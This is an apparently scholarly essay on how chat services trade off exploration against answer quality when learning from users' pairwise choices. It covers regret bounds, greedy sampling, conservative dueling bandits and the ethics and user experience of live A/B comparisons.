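Regularized regret asks a lot of the learner, because it falls to zero only when the model gives every answer exactly the right probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proposes a simpler test called temperature-zero regret. It takes the answer that the reward model ranks first and measures how much worse that answer is than the truly best one. (Temperature is the setting that controls a language model's randomness, and at zero the model always gives its top choice.)

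Kang proves that under ordinary sampling, where the current model generates both answers, total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit however long the service runs. The same holds for DPO.

The result needs realizability, bounded rewards and a technical condition called compactness, which lets a finite list of reward functions stand in for the whole set. It also needs a uniform margin, meaning that under every reward function the learner considers, each prompt has a single best answer that leads all the others by at least some fixed amount. A reward model that ranks the wrong answer first must then differ noticeably from the truth, so it also predicts users' choices noticeably worse. Because every answer keeps some chance of being sampled, the comparisons keep adding evidence against the flawed model. The chance that it still fits best falls exponentially with the number of rounds,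 so the sum of those chances over all rounds is finite.

But the limit can be enormous. Kang's formula implies that the number of rounds before mistakes become rare contains a factor of $e^{8\eta B}$, where $B$ is the largest gap between any reward and the average for its prompt. With $B = 1$, the factor is about 3,000 at $\eta = 1$ and 26 billion at $\eta = 3$.

The simulations went much better than that. Kang used six possible answers and ran 50 trials of 200 rounds at each of three settings, $\eta = 1$, 2 and 3. In all three, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, although the model was still sampling its answers at random. But Kang's program had generated random problems until it found one, the 47th, in which the best answer led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The average lead in that problem was 1.9, enough for users to pick the best answer over the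 runner-up about 87% of the time. Kang also points out that the simulation meets the margin condition only for the true reward function, because the fitted class includes a reward function that ties all six answers.

The margin condition therefore excludes near ties, which account for most of the comparisons needed. A service loses little by choosing wrongly in a near tie, but Kang's finite limit doesn't apply to a service whose options are as closely matched as arXiv's ranking functions.

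### What users receive when regret is zero

Neither guarantee directly measures what users lose. Suppose the service has learned the utilities of A, B and C perfectly and applies the reweighting formula. The table shows the results at three penalty strengths, and how often A would appear in a pair if the reward model wrongly scored it at −1.0.

| | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 3$ | $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
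| Share of answers that are A | 37% | 64% | 98% |
| Share that are B | 56% | 36% | 2% |
| Share that are C | 7% | 0.2% | almost none |
| Regularized regret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean loss from a single answer | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Expected chosen-answer loss, both answers from this model | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Expected chosen-answer loss, one answer from the reference model | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Pairs that include A after the scoring mistake | 1 in 7 | 1 in 114 | 1 in 4 million |

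Regularized regret is zero in every column, including the one where users receive a weaker answer 63% of the time. The model is optimal by this measure because showing A more often would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward. The penalty guards against errors in the reward model, but when the scores are correct, a user who receives C does not benefit from the model staying close to its reference.

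The table also shows a conflict in the case for ordinary sampling. With a weak penalty, users get the best answer almost every time once the service has learned the utilities, but the service has almost no chance of recovering from the scoring mistake. A strong penalty makes recovery quick by continuing to show weaker answers indefinitely. Users still lose answer quality to exploration, but the definition of an optimal model now includes that loss.

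Like XPO, Wu and colleagues' algorithm always draws one of its two answers from the reference model, and their regret doesn't count that answer. At $\eta = 10$, the reference answer raises the expected chosen-answer loss from 0.01 to 0.17 and keeps strong regret at 0.43 per round. Ordinary sampling would draw both answers from the current model, as Kang does, so strictly speaking this algorithm doesn't use it.

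Kang's measure has the opposite gap, since it covers only the top-ranked answer, which users may not see, and leaves out the sampled answers shown to them. In Kang's setting, temperature-zero regret could reach zero at $\eta = 1$ while the service kept showing users pairs with an expected loss of 0.32.

A service could make Kang's measure more relevant by separating learning from serving. It could show sampled pairs on one prompt in a hundred and, on the rest, generate several answers and serve the one the reward model ranks first. Once the ranking is right, users would lose an average of only 0.003 points per prompt to the pairs at $\eta = 1$. Mistakes would last about a hundred times as many prompts, because the service would learn from only one in a hundred, but the total loss from them would still be finite under Kang's assumptions. This is probably the most attractive version of the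 case for ordinary sampling, although it still requires the best answer to be among those the model generates.

### When the better answer wins too easily

The exponential factors can come from the range of rewards as well as from the weak penalty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that all earlier methods, with or without planned exploration, need a number of comparisons that can grow exponentially with this range. They have in mind questions with a single correct solution, where one answer beats another almost every time.

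Suppose two good answers have utilities of 5 and 6, and the service compares each of them with a poor answer of utility 0. The first wins 99.3% of its comparisons and the second 99.8%. By the same 95% rule of thumb as before, telling these rates apart takes about 2,000 comparisons for each answer. If the service instead shows the two good answers side by side, users pick the better one 73% of the time, and about 14 comparisons are enough. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat at large utility gaps, so an answer's win rate against a much worse one barely changes as the answer improves.

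This objection is strongest when the second answer always comes from the reference model. As the current model improves, it starts to win nearly every comparison, even when its answer is far from the best. Li and Yan's example with two rare good answers has the same structure.

Chen and colleagues tested the two pairings by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three iterations, with a reward model making the choices. When the current model wrote both answers, the final model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when the starting model wrote one of them. They conclude that the second pairing stops improving, but its win rate still rose from 86.8% to 89.4% in the last iteration. They also report a large difference in average reward, but their table lists the higher final figure under the pairing that their text describes as worse, so two entries may have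 been switched. The experiment therefore supports their argument only modestly.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the exponential dependence on the reward range with a seventh-power dependence, assuming that choice probabilities are linear in known features. It takes the second answer from a model that the service updates at intervals, and it adds a bonus based on predicted win rates. Defenders of ordinary sampling can keep the updated model and drop the bonus by having the current model write both answers. Chen and colleagues reply that the model's own randomness still leaves too many kinds of answers untried.

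### Answers the reference model rarely writes

The bounded factor keeps an answer from disappearing, but it also limits how much more common a rare answer can become. In the earlier case, the reference model writes a better answer once in 100,000 tries. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 1$, no reward model can raise that rate above 2.7 in 100,000. The theorem is reassuring here only because the optimal model almost never writes the answer either.

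If the answer beats every other by 1 point, $e^\eta$ must be about 100,000 for the optimal model to write it half the time. The regret bound then contains a factor of 100,000, comparable to the earlier wait of 50,000 rounds for the answer to first appear. This suggests that the exponential factor reflects a real delay as well as loose mathematics.

Temperature-zero regret does count the loss from overlooking a rare answer, but the constants in Kang's bound obscure how many rounds it can take to learn about that answer. They depend on how much a wrong reward function worsens predictions on the reference model's own answers. If the function is wrong only about an answer that the model writes once in 100,000 tries, its predictions are only slightly worse, and the number of rounds in the bound grows with the inverse square of that difference.

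The guarantees for ordinary sampling describe how well a service learns to choose among responses its model already tends to write. That may be enough for tax questions but not for original proofs.

### Exploration supplied by variety among users

Users and their prompts also add variety. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) studied services that choose one option for each person based on some of that person's characteristics. For example, a clinic might estimate how the benefit of each of two treatments depends on a patient's age and weight, then give each patient the treatment that looks better for them.

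Such a clinic never experiments deliberately, but different patients receive different treatments, and both estimates keep improving. Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options and linear rewards (or common extensions such as logistic ones), this greedy approach can match the growth rate of the best exploring algorithms. They require a condition called covariate diversity:

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^{\top}\,\mathbb{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0 > 0 \quad \text{for every } u$$

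The vector $X$ holds a person's characteristics, and $u$ defines a flat boundary that splits the population in two. The condition requires the people on each side to vary in every characteristic. A greedy choice between two linear estimates splits the population this way, so each option keeps receiving a varied group of people however wrong the current estimates are.

The condition fails if one option can have the same advantage with everyone. In the formula, this advantage would correspond to a characteristic that equals 1 for every person, and some boundaries would then put the whole population on one side. An option that looked worse for everyone would receive no further trials, as in an ordinary bandit. Bastani and colleagues show that without covariate diversity, the greedy approach sometimes still succeeds but can otherwise have linear regret.

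Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, found that even a little randomness in the characteristics can provide enough exploration. In their model, an adversary chooses the characteristics, and random noise of size $\sigma$ then perturbs them. If a single set of weights determines the rewards of all options, the greedy algorithm's regret is roughly $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of characteristics, and the service needs no initial data. If each option has its own weights, the service must first collect a few observations of every option. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) tightened these bounds and extended them to cases where the weights have a known structure.

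Bastani and colleagues also cite empirical support from a 2018 study by Bietti and others, in which the greedy approach outperformed a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. In Bastani and colleagues' own simulations, the greedy approach did better than standard exploring algorithms when covariate diversity held but could do badly otherwise.

Chat fits the more favorable of Kannan and colleagues' two cases in one respect, because a single reward model scores every answer to every prompt. One user's comparison of two explanations of a mortgage can help the model score explanations of a pension more accurately. Prompts also vary widely, so a style that scores poorly on most prompts will score best on some, and the service will test it on those.

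The analogy fails when the prompts vary but the answers do not. If the model almost never asks a clarifying question before answering, even a million prompts will produce few comparisons that involve one. Pairwise choices make this worse, because a feature that both answers share cancels out. Comparing two confident answers doesn't show whether users would have preferred a hesitant one. A quality that everyone values, such as correctness, also resembles the fixed advantage that covariate diversity rules out. Users' differing tastes help only if the service can see what distinguishes the users. Otherwise, their disagreements look like noise.

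A developer can vary the answers without a formula for uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest drawing answers from several language models or at several temperatures. This would widen the range of comparisons, but some users would receive answers from a weaker model or a more erratic temperature setting. The service would then have moved part of the way toward planned exploration.

Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm offers a way to decide when exploration is worth doing. It starts without exploring and uses the data it collects to test whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. It switches to an exploring algorithm only if the test fails. A failure also shows which option has too few varied observations, so a chat service with a similar test could either show that kind of answer to randomly selected users or drop it based on the evidence it already has.

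## The case for exploring only within a limit set by a trusted model

Regret sums losses over a long run, regardless of which users bear them. A service could have low total regret and still give its first few thousand users poor responses, and those users may leave before it improves. A company that already runs a decent model therefore has a reason to limit the losses from exploration at every moment, even if exploring would improve the service later. In conservative exploration, the service may explore only while the total quality users have received so far stays above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline model would have given them. The company chooses $\alpha$, the share of the baseline's quality it is willing to risk.

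### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out this idea for numerical rewards. They imagine a company that wants to try new content on its landing page but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. If $\mu_0$ is the expected reward of the default page and $r_s$ that of the page shown in round $s$, the following must hold after every round $t$:

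$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, t\, \mu_0$$

The left side minus the right side is the company's budget for risk. In one of their simulations, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the default page is worth 0.5, so showing the default adds 0.05 to the budget each time. Showing a page worth 0.4 subtracts 0.05, and showing a page worth 0.6 adds 0.15.

The company doesn't know what the untested pages are worth, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses the lowest value consistent with the data, which is zero for a page that has never been shown. The first experiment could therefore use up 0.45 of the budget, and the company has to show the default nine times to build up that much. From then on, an ordinary bandit algorithm proposes a page each round. The company shows it if the budget would stay at or above zero in the worst case, and otherwise shows the default.

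A company could also limit its losses by running an A/B test on 10% of its visitors. Wu and colleagues object that the test may take too long if the options perform similarly, while stopping early wastes the potential improvement. Another simple method is to save up enough budget for all the exploration in advance, but this multiplies worst-case regret by a factor on the order of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the regret, and Wu and colleagues prove that every algorithm must incur extra regret of roughly that size in the worst case.

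*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to options with observable features. With its algorithm, CLUCB, the added term no longer grows with time. CLUCB adds the lowest total reward that its own choices could plausibly have earned to the known reward from the baseline rounds, and allows an experiment only if the sum meets the limit.

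### Why the older test fails on choices

That test requires total utility, but pairwise choices reveal only differences in utility. A worst-case test must therefore allow for all utilities being lower, however many more choices are collected.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) prove in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that this can be a serious problem. In their counterexample, each round offers two answers and the baseline is always the weaker one, so every possible pair is safe. With $\alpha = 0.05$, all utilities lie between 0.5 and 0.74. But the choices are also consistent with utilities between 0 and 0.24, and CLUCB's test has to allow for those lower values for the learner's pairs while using the baseline's true utility. With high probability, the service falls back on the baseline in at least 47.5% of rounds, however long it runs, and its regret grows linearly.

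This happens even though the service knows the baseline's utilities exactly. Deb and colleagues point out that a modified test could use that knowledge by estimating how much each answer's utility differs from the baseline's. The unknown level would then cancel out, and the test would work in this example. Their result therefore rules out transferring CLUCB's test unchanged, but not every test based on utilities.

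### Scoring answers against the best one

Deb and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each answer a score, defined as its chance of beating the best answer available for that prompt:

$$s(x) = P(x \text{ beats } x^*) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,u^*-u_x}}$$

The best answer scores 0.5, since it would tie with itself. In the running example, B scores 0.38 and C scores 0.12. These scores depend only on utility differences, so the service can estimate them from choices alone. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the displayed answers in round $i$ and $b_i$ is the baseline's answer, the limit becomes

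$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\max\{s(x_i),\,s(y_i)\} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}s(b_i) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The limit applies only to the better answer in each pair, as in weak regret, so any pair containing the baseline meets it. When the exploration budget runs out, the service can therefore show the baseline beside whichever answer it would learn most from. If it showed the baseline beside itself, it would stop learning just when it was too uncertain to explore.

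Their first algorithm, MaxInP-BC, assumes that an answer's utility is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Each round goes as follows:

1. The service estimates the weights from all past choices, along with the range of weights that those choices leave plausible.
2. It discards every answer that is certainly worse than another available answer.
3. From the remaining answers, it picks the two whose utility difference is most uncertain. This is the candidate pair. It uses the uncertainty to calculate $c$, an upper limit on how far any remaining answer can fall short of the best.
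4. The better answer in the candidate pair must score at least $\frac12 - \frac{c}{4}$, because the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds one quarter. The service shows the pair if the budget would stay at or above zero after adding $\frac12 - \frac{c}{4} - (1-\alpha)s(b)$.
5. Otherwise, it shows the baseline's answer beside the remaining answer whose difference from the baseline is most uncertain, and adds $\alpha s(b)$ to the budget.
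6. It records the user's choice and uses it in the next estimate, whichever pair it showed.

The fallback in step 5 keeps at least half of the candidate pair's uncertainty. If the baseline's difference from each candidate answer were known precisely, the difference between the two candidates would be too.

### What a risky pair costs

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the baseline scores 0.45, which puts it 0.2 points of utility below the best answer. A candidate pair then changes the budget by $0.0725 - c/4$, so pairs with $c$ below 0.29 add to it. A fallback adds 0.0225. The table shows how many fallbacks the service needs, starting from an empty budget, before it can show a candidate pair.

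| Largest possible shortfall, $c$ | Change in budget | Fallbacks needed first | Fallbacks needed if the service knows only that the baseline scores at least 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.0525 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.0 | −0.1775 | 8 | 10 |
| 2.0 | −0.4275 | 19 | 22 |

At $c = 0.5$, three fallbacks bring the budget to 0.0675, and showing the candidate then reduces it to 0.015. If $c$ stayed at 0.5, the service could show candidate pairs in three rounds out of ten. But both kinds of round provide information, so $c$ tends to fall. Deb and colleagues prove that the total number of fallbacks is finite.

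With high probability, MaxInP-BC meets the limit in every round, and its strong regret after $T$ rounds is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\,\sqrt{T} \;+\; \Delta_h \left(\frac{d}{\alpha\,\kappa\,s_{\min}}\right)^{2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\Delta_h$ is the largest utility gap between the baseline and the best answer, $s_{\min}$ is the baseline's score at that gap, and $\kappa$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible gap between any two answers. The first term grows with $d$ and $T$ just as it does for MaxInP, the same algorithm without the limit. The second is the added cost of caution, and it does not grow with $T$.

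Deb and colleagues conclude that the loss from the safety limit is negligible over long horizons, but the horizon may have to be extremely long. Halving $\alpha$ quadruples the added term, and widening the range of utilities from two points to five multiplies it by about 250. One example has ten features, utilities that span at most two points, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a baseline that never scores below 0.45. If feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, the fitting penalty is 1 and the confidence level is 95%, the theorem allows up to about 5.5 billion fallbacks. The algorithm may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular product would make up that loss within its lifetime.

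### Budgets that do not refill

The added loss stays finite because each baseline round adds to the allowance for exploration. Wu and colleagues observed in their work on numerical rewards that the problem becomes hopeless if the total allowance is fixed no matter how many rounds there are. A company would face this problem if it tolerated a set number of bad answers per year, regardless of traffic.

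Deb, Saha and Banerjee (2024), in *Think Before You Duel*, studied learning from pairwise choices under a fixed budget. Each displayed option uses up some resource, such as advertising money, and the learner must stay within a total budget. In their three-option example, the best option uses one unit each time it appears and the other two use none. The best option beats the second with probability $\frac12 + \epsilon$ and the third with probability $\frac12 + 2\epsilon$. When the budget runs out, the learner must continue with one of the options that use none, so it needs to learn which of them does better against the best.

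Comparing the free options with each other doesn't answer this question, because users choose between them at random. The learner has to test each against the costly option, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, or several hundred when $\epsilon$ is 0.05. If the budget is much smaller than that, regret grows linearly. With numerical rewards, the learner could try both free options and see which earned more.

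This obstacle disappears when an option that is better against one rival is also better against the others, as under the Bradley–Terry model, because the free comparison is then enough to rank the options. But Deb, Saha and Banerjee also prove that regret can grow linearly under any preference structure if the budget is small compared with the number of options divided by $\epsilon$.

### Results in simulation

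In the 2026 paper, Deb and colleagues tested MaxInP-BC on artificial data with 50 answers per round, ten features and $\alpha = 0.05$. The baseline was an answer that 14% of the others beat. They ran 50 random instances of 10,000 rounds each and tracked a safety ratio, which is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's. The limit requires a ratio of at least 0.95.

Without the limit, MaxInP's average ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below 0.95 for about the first 100 rounds. The most informative pair can consist of two poor answers, and nothing prevented MaxInP from showing such pairs. MaxInP-BC's average ratio never fell below 0.991, but its regret was 1.39 times MaxInP's. Always choosing the baseline was also safe, but its regret was 3.5 times MaxInP-BC's. When Deb and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and the number of features, MaxInP-BC met the limit in every setting, while MaxInP violated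 it in all but the loosest.

A weighted sum of features is a crude model of how people judge text. The second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, works with any class of utility functions for which the service has a prediction method with a known limit on its cumulative error. It draws answers at random, and an answer is less likely to be drawn the further it is predicted to fall below the top one. With three answers, A, B and C, and a typical sharpness setting of 20, A would appear 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%.

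BTIGW-BC draws both answers this way when its accumulated credits cover a quarter of the highest total regret it could have incurred. Otherwise, it pairs the baseline with a single random draw. In simulations with 40 answers per round and $\alpha = 0.02$, the average ratio of the unrestricted version started at 0.862 and stayed below the required 0.98 for about 190 rounds. BTIGW-BC stayed at or above 1.014, so the better of its two displayed answers outscored the baseline on average throughout, but it incurred 2.69 times as much regret as the unrestricted version. Using only the baseline incurred 2.47 times as much regret as BTIGW-BC. When the limit was looser ($\alpha$ of 0.05 or more) or there were only ten answers, BTIGW-BC matched or beat the unrestricted version.

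The simulated service had to choose among 64 possible utility functions, one of which was exactly right. A reward model for text is a large neural network, and a company is unlikely to have a proven limit on its cumulative error.

### What the guarantee needs

The safety results in these experiments don't follow from the theorems. Deb and colleagues state that they tuned the algorithms outside the theory, and for MaxInP-BC they shrank the margin of error on the estimated weights to a twentieth of the size the theorem requires. In the budget example, a pair with $c = 0.1$ under the shrunken margin would have $c = 2$ under the full margin, so it would need 19 fallbacks instead of none.

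They chose this setting by testing candidates on separate simulated instances and taking the one with the lowest regret that still met the limit. A chat service couldn't search this way without exposing users to the settings that failed. The reported ratios are also averages over 50 instances, so individual instances could have violated the limit even if the average met it.

The service must also know something about the baseline's score. Years of experience with a model may show how often users prefer it to another model, but the score is its chance of beating the best answer available for each prompt, and the service doesn't know which answer that is. Deb and colleagues show that upper and lower bounds on the score are enough, and that the service can derive crude ones from $\Delta_h$. The last column of the earlier table uses such bounds. However, if the company knew only that the baseline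 is never more than two points below the best answer, each fallback would add only 0.006 to the budget, and a pair with $c = 0.5$ would need 17 fallbacks.

### Who can still receive bad answers

The limit applies to a running total over all users. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a service could spread its allowance evenly by showing every user a pair whose better answer was about 0.09 points below the baseline, a difference few would notice. It could also give 19 users the baseline and then show the twentieth two worthless answers. Both approaches would meet the limit, but the second would leave 50,000 of every million users with nothing useful.

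MaxInP-BC isn't designed to use its budget this way, because it discards answers it has identified as bad. But the limit itself doesn't prevent it, and it also allows the service to build up budget on requests for party themes and use it on questions about medication. Scores also give less protection where the baseline is already weak. If the baseline is four points below the best answer, it scores only 0.018, so replacing it with something far worse uses up at most 0.017 of the budget. The same failure can use up 0.43 on a prompt where the baseline scores 0.45.

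The limit has another gap because it counts only the better answer in each pair. Suppose B is the baseline and the service falls back on showing it beside C. This round counts as a success and adds 0.019 to the budget, yet adding C raises the expected loss of the chosen answer from 0.5 to 0.77. This increase is capped at 0.28 only if users read both answers and judge them reasonably well. The cap also excludes harms that utility does not measure.

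The guarantee covers the probability that an answer would win, not what happens to users. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), motivated by applications in health care and investment, applies the limit to the rewards actually received. A chat service that records only users' choices can't do the same, because it has no such rewards to add up.

### A limit on every pair

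Researchers working with numerical rewards have also studied a stricter rule that applies in every round. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), each action must have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's, so good rounds can't make up for bad ones. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same rule. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies it to recommender systems to avoid showing anyone recommendations they would strongly dislike. A related precedent in search engines is safe re-ranking, which keeps experimental rankings close to a trusted one.

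Deb and colleagues leave to future work a rule that applies to each displayed pair separately. If such a rule counted only the better answer in each pair, their fallback would always satisfy it. In the budget example, the service would show a candidate pair only when $c$ was 0.29 or less, and no number of earlier fallbacks would make $c = 0.5$ acceptable. This would prevent the twentieth user's case, but the baseline could still appear beside a terrible answer unless both answers had to meet the limit. The table compares the three rules, with B as the baseline and $\alpha = 0.05$. Showing B alone would give a loss of 0.5.

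| Displayed pair | Expected chosen-answer loss | Allowed by a limit on the running total? | Allowed if the better answer must pass every time? | Allowed if both answers must pass every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | 0.24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B and C | 0.77 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C and an equally bad answer | 2.00 | After 13 baseline rounds | No | No |

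None of the rules matches what users can expect to lose. Both rules that count only the better answer allow B beside C, a pair that leaves users worse off than B alone. The strictest rule forbids A beside C, a pair that leaves users better off on average. The strictest rule makes more sense when users can't tell a good answer from a bad one, since C is then dangerous whatever appears next to it.

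The strictest rule also makes it hard to start learning. A new service may have no proof that any answer except the baseline's is good enough. It could then compare the baseline only with itself, which would teach it nothing about other answers. To get started, it would need evidence other than its users' choices, such as comparisons by paid raters.

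## The case for keeping exploration away from live users

A service that needs paid raters to get started could keep relying on them and never explore on its users. People who favor this argue that someone who asks a chatbot about a rash came for help, and that better answers for later users don't justify giving that person a worse answer.

### Who pays and who benefits

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) put this complaint in economic terms in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*. An externality is a side effect that one party's presence imposes on another. A service passes over the option it currently rates highest only to benefit later users, so exploration can be seen as a burden that future users impose on the current one. They also point out that when people choose for themselves, as with product recommendations, a company has to give them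 some incentive to try options for strangers' benefit. A chat user has less control, because the service decides what appears on the screen.

Exploration can also harm some groups of users more than others. Raghavan and colleagues studied LinUCB, a standard algorithm that gives uncertain options a bonus, in a stylized example inspired by driving directions. When LinUCB served only the minority group, that group's total regret stayed below a constant. When it served the majority as well, the minority's regret grew at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of users. The additional data from the majority made service worse for the minority, even though a single policy would have been best for everyone.

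In a slight variation of the example, the minority did much better with the majority present, so serving each group separately is not a general remedy. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the minority's outcomes with and without the majority. They also show that a greedy algorithm almost eliminates the harm to minorities when the data are varied enough. Their model uses numerical rewards, so the results don't transfer directly to pairwise choices, but they support the defenders of ordinary sampling at least as much as those who would never show users a comparison.

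*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) lists three principles for experiments run by autonomous systems: protecting users' autonomy, minimizing their risk and distributing that risk fairly. Meeting one doesn't guarantee the others, because a user can agree to a risk that is too high, and a tiny risk can keep falling on the same people. Bird and colleagues consider these questions urgent because companies are trying out such systems on a massive scale and the questions affect services such as transportation and health care.

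*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) goes further and puts the risks of exploration on a par with those of releasing an untested system. Its examples include the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Such cases show that immature technology can harm the public, but the cars weren't trying out maneuvers to learn from them, so the cases provide little evidence about planned exploration.

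### Costs that regret leaves out

Regret doesn't include the time users spend reading a second answer. Most of that time goes to near ties, which add almost no regret per display. Suppose each answer is 300 words long and users read 240 words a minute, so a second answer takes 75 seconds to read. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 9,600 comparisons to identify the better of two answers when it wins 51% of the time, so users would spend about 200 hours reading second answers. When the better answer wins 88% of the time, a handful of comparisons is enough, and the reading takes a few minutes.

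Regret is measured against the best answer the model can write, so if all its possible answers are wrong, the least wrong one still has zero regret. The formulas leave out the possibility that the user might have been better off with a search engine or a lawyer. This problem also arises when the model shows a single wrong answer, but a pairwise comparison also requires the user to read two wrong answers and choose the better one.

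Averages can hide rare, severe harm. If one exploratory answer in 100,000 puts someone in the hospital, and that counts as a loss of 1,000 points, the average loss is 0.01 points per answer. That is half the strong regret of the near tie above. Many of the theorems assume a narrow range of rewards, which rules out a loss as large as 1,000 points.

Checking for such harm on live users also exposes many of them to it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the service would need about 300,000 displays without an injury. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, it should expect three injuries in that many displays. The service would also need a way to learn of injuries, because a user's pick doesn't reveal what happened afterward.

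### When the wrong answer reads better

People usually pick a good answer when one is on the screen, which keeps chosen-answer loss low, but they may pick a worse one when they can't judge the answers themselves. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and advises calling a pharmacist. The other says a couple of tablets with food will be fine. The user may pick the second because it is shorter, more reassuring, and gives the permission they were hoping for. If they start bleeding three days later, they may never connect it with the answer.

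A small calculation shows when a second answer protects the user. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer from the model is right, and $q$ the chance that a user who sees one right and one wrong answer picks the wrong one. With a single answer, the user gets correct advice with probability $p$. With two independent samples, the probability is

$$p + p(1-p)(1-2q)$$

The second answer helps if $q$ is below one half and hurts if $q$ is above that. The table shows how often users end up with wrong advice when the model's usual answer is right 90% of the time. In the last row, the service pairs the usual answer with an exploratory one that is right half the time.

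| What the service shows | Users pick the wrong answer 12% of the time | 50% of the time | 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One usual answer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two usual answers | 3% | 10% | 14% |
| A usual and an exploratory answer | 11% | 30% | 40% |

With ordinary sampling, users who judge well gain a lot from a second answer, and users who judge badly lose a little. When the second answer is exploratory, even good judges end up slightly worse off, and bad judges get wrong advice four times as often. These figures assume that the two answers' errors are independent. Samples from the same model often repeat a mistake, and then the second answer helps or harms users less.

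The value of $q$ also determines what the service learns. If it is 50%, users' picks contain no information about which answer is correct. If it is 70%, a reward model trained on those picks will score the dangerous answer higher, and later users will receive it more often. The argument against live exploration is therefore strongest for questions users can't judge, because exploration there does the most harm and produces the least useful data. It is much weaker for questions of taste, such as which of two wedding toasts sounds better, because the user is the best judge available.

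Users who discover the mistake later may be unable to correct their feedback. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, ChatGPT's users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it, even if they had learned something new.

### How users experience the prompts

Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey offers some evidence that giving feedback is not a heavy burden. Of the 442 respondents who had used at least one of ChatGPT's feedback features, 95.1% found it easy. About 78% of all respondents felt confident that they could evaluate systems like ChatGPT. But the survey didn't cover comparisons the service starts on its own, and users can be confident but wrong, as the warfarin user might be.

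Complaints on OpenAI's community forum show what can go wrong with side-by-side comparisons, but not how often, because they come from people annoyed enough to write. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, an iPad user describes two narrow columns that cut off the edges of the text, so reading both answers means scrolling sideways repeatedly. When short of time, this user skips the comparison or picks at random.

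Another user, in *I like the way you had it before*, calls the comparisons a hindrance to coding and recalls that they used to be easier to dismiss. Several people in *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"* report that earlier messages disappeared after they picked an answer, and one claims to have lost about two weeks of consulting work. That sounds like a software fault rather than a cost of exploration itself, but a user shown only one answer wouldn't have encountered it.

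The iPad user's most serious complaint is about the timing of a comparison, which appeared late one night in the middle of a Temporary Chat about end-of-life planning and a father's Alzheimer's disease. The user found it jarring and wants OpenAI to stop showing comparisons in conversations about death, trauma or psychological distress. Such an interruption can hurt even when both answers are good, so no measure of answer quality would detect the harm.

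### Telling users and letting them refuse

Users get some notice. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a forum user quotes the on-screen text as "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT". The notice appears with the answers and includes no warning that one might be worse. The user objects to unpaid testing, asks for a way to opt out and deletes the chat whenever a comparison appears, while the iPad user just skips the comparison. The interface may have changed between the two posts, but the user who deletes chats hasn't found an acceptable way to refuse.

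Google says feedback in AI Studio is "always voluntary" and tells users not to give it on conversations containing sensitive, confidential or personal information. Users can therefore keep their data out of the feedback system, but they can't avoid exploratory answers by declining to vote, because they have already been shown both answers. To protect users as well as their data, Google would have to ask them before showing the second answer.

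Companies rarely ask for consent before running other online experiments either. Meyer, in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*, estimates that someone using Microsoft's Bing search engine is in about fifteen experiments on any given day. Users couldn't tolerate a consent request for each one, but they could tolerate a single setting that turns comparisons off. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users in A/B tests don't give consent and seldom know about the test. For sensitive topics, it recommends using platforms where researchers can get informed consent or explain the experiment to participants afterward. A chat service could do something similar by telling users when it discovers that an answer they picked was wrong.

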